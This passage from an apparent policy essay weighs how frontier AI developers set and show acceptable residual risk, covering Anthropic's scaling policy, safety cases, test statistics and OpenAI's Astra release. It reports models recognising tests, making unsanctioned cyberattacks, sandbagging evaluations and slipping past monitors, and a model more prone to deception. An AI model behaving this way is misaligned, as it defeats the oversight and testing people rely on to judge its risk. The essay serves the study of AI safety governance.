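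The proposal takes the decision away from developers without requiring anyone to calculate a probability, so it avoids the objection that risk estimates are unreliable. But like the company frameworks, it gives no figure for how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. The agencies would have to judge that when they matched safeguards to levels, and the proposal doesn't require them to state their judgement.

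### Weighing benefits and rivals

Anthropic used to present its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) blog that gives their own views.

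Anthropic's main argument is that this is a collective action problem, because the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. If one company pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, it falls behind and less responsible companies take the lead. Anthropic says it would then lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". On this view, a developer that keeps to its own limit regardless of what others do could leave the world less safe.

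The policy now separates commitments that Anthropic makes regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. The old policy had a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

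Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses both overall and marginal risk and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy its models. It can conclude that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high and still go ahead. If the decision rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the report. This adds scrutiny, but everyone who approves the decision has a formal role in the company's governance.

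The invented example shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a rival has already released a poorly guarded model, raising the expected number of successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.055 a year. An unguarded release of the new model would still raise that number to 0.1.

| | No rival model | Rival model already released |
|---|---|---|
| Successes a year before release | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| Increase without safeguards | 0.09 | 0.045 |
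| Increase with 95% effective safeguards | 0.0045 | 0.00225 |
| Total after release | 0.0145 | 0.05725 |
| Tolerance of 0.003 on the increase | Fails | Passes |

The model and its safeguards are the same in both columns, but the model passes in the second only because the world has become more dangerous. Total risk after release is about four times higher in that column. If the regulator fixed the baseline at a world without AI, the model would add 0.0045 and fail regardless of what the rival had done. The test would then in effect be a limit on absolute risk.

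The numbers also support Anthropic's argument. If the developer in the second column holds its model back, the total falls by only about 4%, from 0.05725 to 0.055. But the public loses whatever good the model would have done, and the developer may lose its influence over the rest of the industry.

But every developer can reason this way. If ten companies each add 0.0029, each one passes, but together they add 0.029, nearly ten times the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues generally favour measuring the increase in risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they warn about this problem. If companies may also count the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Koessler and colleagues also say the limit should apply to the number of extra harms, not the percentage increase, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse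 than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. They also doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause would have. The policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic largely assesses itself. But they accept that the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

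Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility.

The strongest of these criticisms follows from Anthropic's own argument. If no company can realistically keep a strict limit alone, the remedy is a limit that binds them all, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic should have pushed harder for one. The collective action argument gives a single company good reason to hesitate before stopping alone, but it does not justify a marginal standard for governments, because a government can restrain every developer in its territory at once. A national limit would still need to address rivals abroad.

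### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the pace of progress relative to the baseline rate.

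Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the finding was about a trend. Counting expected progress also makes sense for safety, because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time it shows up in test results.

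Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to work on a list of goals. According to Zinner, it plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, and pursue ambitious security research. None of these goals is a limit on residual risk. Under its previous policy, Anthropic promised to make an affirmative case, at an earlier research threshold, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It now recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" of this kind, but doesn't commit to providing one itself.

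Outsiders can't easily check the finding either. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn about the risk as well as what Anthropic will promise to do about it.

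All this is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risk below the company's threshold. Anthropic could stay within the wording by defining its threshold as an amount of marginal risk, because the pledge lets each company choose the kind of threshold it uses. But it would have to say in advance how much marginal risk is too much, and Williams and Freund describe no such figure. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes regardless of what rivals do. The new policy may be a more honest account of what the company would do, but it is a weaker promise than the one Anthropic made in Seoul.

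### Facts and value judgements

Evidence could settle part of this dispute. Regulators could give several independent teams the same information about a model and see whether their risk estimates fall on the same side of a limit. If the estimates usually did, the case for relying on capability thresholds alone would weaken. Records of near misses and small-scale harms would show whether the estimates were roughly right as well as consistent.

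The effect of one company's restraint is also a factual question. Anthropic expects that a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning and might have prompted action on the wider problem. There is little evidence for either prediction.

Other parts of the dispute are value judgements. People have to decide how much benefit would justify an expected death, how much weight to give future generations, and how many safe models they would block to avoid releasing a dangerous one. They must also decide whether a developer should answer only for the risk it adds to today's world, or for the risk its model would pose if no rival had gone first. Two people could agree on every number in the table above and still disagree about whether to release the model.

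Developers know the most about what their models can do, so they have to supply much of the evidence. But that knowledge doesn't give them special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. The case for having a public authority decide that is stronger, even if its first limits have to be rough.

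## Whether a developer can show that residual risk is low enough

Whoever sets the tolerance, the developer has to show that a particular model meets it. Operators in other industries often do this with a safety case, and since 2024 researchers have tried to adapt the format to frontier AI.

### How a safety case for a model would run

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a developer can't complete the argument until someone has decided how much risk is unacceptable.

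Clymer and colleagues (2024) gave the argument a more definite shape. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it, their framework covers a fixed "deployment window" and counts a harm as catastrophic if it causes thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer's top claim is that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its intended setting during that window. To support this, the developer lists the ways the system could cause one and argues against each. Clymer and colleagues offer four kinds of argument:

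- **Inability:** the model isn't capable of causing the harm, even if it or a user tries.
- **Control:** the model might be capable of it, but monitoring, access limits and other barriers would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could get past the barriers but would behave as intended anyway.
- **Deference:** a more capable AI adviser, which people have good reason to believe, judges the model to be safe.

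The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the easiest of these to test, but it is also the first to go out of date, because the next model may have that ability. The developer must then rely on the other arguments, which have weaker evidence.

Feakins and colleagues, safety engineering researchers at the University of York, think this literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out most of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the bird-strike test is only one piece of the evidence. The argument in AI safety cases is mostly that a finished model is safe because the developer couldn't find a problem. The York researchers want developers to start the safety case before training, when they can still change the data or the design, and to continue it until the model is retired.

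They also propose that developers record every action they take on a residual risk and name a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the risk that remains. In one example, a developer can't remove all knowledge relevant to weapons from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests and adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. But training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, so the risk owner has to accept that side effect too.

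The criticism is fair, and a record of this kind would let others check later whether each safeguard worked. But the comparison with engines is limited, because nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from decisions about its training as well as engineers can predict from physics how a turbine blade will behave under load. Developers therefore depend on testing more than engine makers do.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss a problem that arises for ALARP when a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity of that harm seems infinite. They respond by applying ALARP's test of gross disproportion. That doesn't work if the harm really is infinite, because any reduction in its probability would then justify any finite cost.

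ALARP needs a finite value for the harm prevented. If the developer counts only the 8 billion people alive today, at the £2 million per death from the earlier plant example, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would prevent 8 expected deaths, worth £16 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to £160 million on that reduction. Counting future generations as well would make the figure far larger. The calculation also assumes that the developer can detect a change this small, which no practical test could do.

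### What clean tests can support

Suppose a developer runs a model through *n* tests and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Running 10,000 tests without a failure supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model would fail about 300 times in a million uses. To support a claim of 1 in a billion, the figure from aviation, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure. A single failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

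Even these bounds are too low unless the tests are independent and representative of real use. Developers often run the same scenario many times. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 runs each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the developer effectively has only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3%.

A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem. Suppose it would misbehave only when it believed the situation was real, and it recognises 90% of the tests. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 results are informative, which raises the bound to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can show how it would behave in real use.

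A failure rate measured on a fixed set of requests applies to people who ask at random, but attackers look for the requests that work and share them. Layers of safeguards don't necessarily solve this. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same tricks fool both.

### Estimating a risk and adding it to others

A quantitative risk model splits the path to a harm into steps that experts can estimate. Take the earlier invented example, in which an unguarded model added 0.09 successful cyberattacks a year. Experts might have reached that figure by estimating that the model would create 30 extra attackers, that each would make 2 attempts a year, and that each attempt would have a 0.15% chance of success:

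30 × 2 × 0.0015 = 0.09.

Suppose the experts are 95% confident that each of the three estimates is within a factor of 3 of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the 95% range for the result runs from about 0.013 to 0.6. To meet the tolerance of 0.003, safeguards would have to stop about 78% of the increase at the bottom of that range, 96.7% at the central estimate, and 99.5% at the top. The range would be wider if the experts had overestimated or underestimated all three quantities for the same reason.

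A developer also needs to know the total risk from all the ways a model could do harm. In principle, the developer can add up the chances of each catastrophe to get an upper bound on the chance that at least one happens. Ten risks of 1 in 1,000 give a total of at most 1 in 100, so a model can stay within ten separate limits and still exceed an overall one.

A developer's risk estimates can be hard to add up, because one may be a probability and another only the word "low", and the harms may be in different units, such as deaths and dollars. Risks also interact. If someone steals a model, the developer can no longer monitor its use, which makes both misuse and loss of control more likely, so estimates of those risks that assume the monitoring works will be too low. The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically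 list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Anthropic's August report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. The section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, contains eight main claims. One is an inability argument that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another, closer to a trustworthiness argument, is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Others concern control, including a claim that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists.

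The "very unlikely" claim rests on four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. From two of the arguments, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that hides its aims during tests could undermine several at once. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

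Anthropic put the overall risk from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in its February report. It hasn't published a figure that this estimate must stay under, so a reader can't tell how much further the rating could rise before Anthropic would stop.

Three METR researchers reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

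The reviewers therefore accepted the conclusion mostly because of the model's limited capabilities, and the next models could be more capable. A finding of low risk isn't very reassuring if the method might have missed high risk. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples that appear only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

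METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Even with this access, METR wrote in its accompanying assessment of research at Anthropic that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

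### OpenAI's release of Astra

OpenAI faced a harder decision with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The evidence about its capabilities was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the benchmark in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

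OpenAI had less evidence about the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also had classifiers that look for abuse, stricter treatment of risky accounts, and limits on who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Residual risk depends on how much misuse gets past all these layers together, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

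OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it couldn't easily do its assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. If there were 300 independent runs, Astra's true rate could still be 1%.

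Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a very different result after Astra's release. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Astra made unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real use. But Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, pointed out that Astra also attacked targets it had stated were real. OpenAI's clean result did not hold in AISI's scenarios, and real use will bring many scenarios that neither team has tried.

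Astra's reasoning had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. Fewer flags could therefore mean better behaviour or worse detection. OpenAI's other tests point towards better behaviour, but a safety case that relies on monitoring has to rule out worse detection.

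The company concluded that Astra's safeguards met the "sufficiently minimize" standard of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and released the model on September 3. It did not state a risk tolerance for the release.

The standard sometimes stops a release. Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Jackson, had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result, but it doesn't show where the bar is or whether the original Astra cleared it by much.

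### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

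The financial journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

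The written dissent is a particularly good idea, because the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI. The guidelines, as described, also don't set a level of risk at which a leader has to use the veto, so two leaders could agree on the risk in a safety case and still vote differently.

By November OpenAI had made some of its safeguards much more specific. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that a central system could stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Outsiders could check a figure like that, but to estimate residual risk from it, they would also need to know how often the monitors miss something and how much harm a model could do in 35 seconds.

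### Whether a flawed argument is worth having

Some critics think safety cases are the wrong thing to ask for at this stage. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The worry is that a company that has to argue for safety will look for supporting evidence. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

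Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims. Their claims about loss of control are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Publication would also make it easier to tell which investigators do good work.

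These objections are strong reasons not to use a safety case as the sole test for deployment, but weaker reasons not to write one. Because Anthropic set out its argument claim by claim, METR's reviewers could accept the conclusion while disputing the reasons for it, which they could not have done if Anthropic had only assured them that the risk was low. But the reviewers also needed examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, so a published argument is of limited use without the evidence behind it.

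Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Developers could train hidden flaws into some models and ask auditors who don't know which models are flawed to find them. If the auditors caught 30 out of 30 flawed models, the 3/*n* rule would put their miss rate below about 10%. With a miss rate of 10% and no false alarms, a clean audit would reduce a prior 10% chance that a new model was misaligned to about 1%. This would be real progress, but 1% is still far above the probabilities that aviation regulators require. The result would also depend on whether flaws that arise naturally are as easy to find as planted ones.

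Developers could also predict, before release, how often a model will take unauthorised actions in real use, and then let outsiders count those actions. A company whose predictions held up over several releases would earn some trust in its estimates of small failures. If its predictions were wrong by a factor of ten, nobody should rely on its estimates of catastrophic risk, which are much harder to make.
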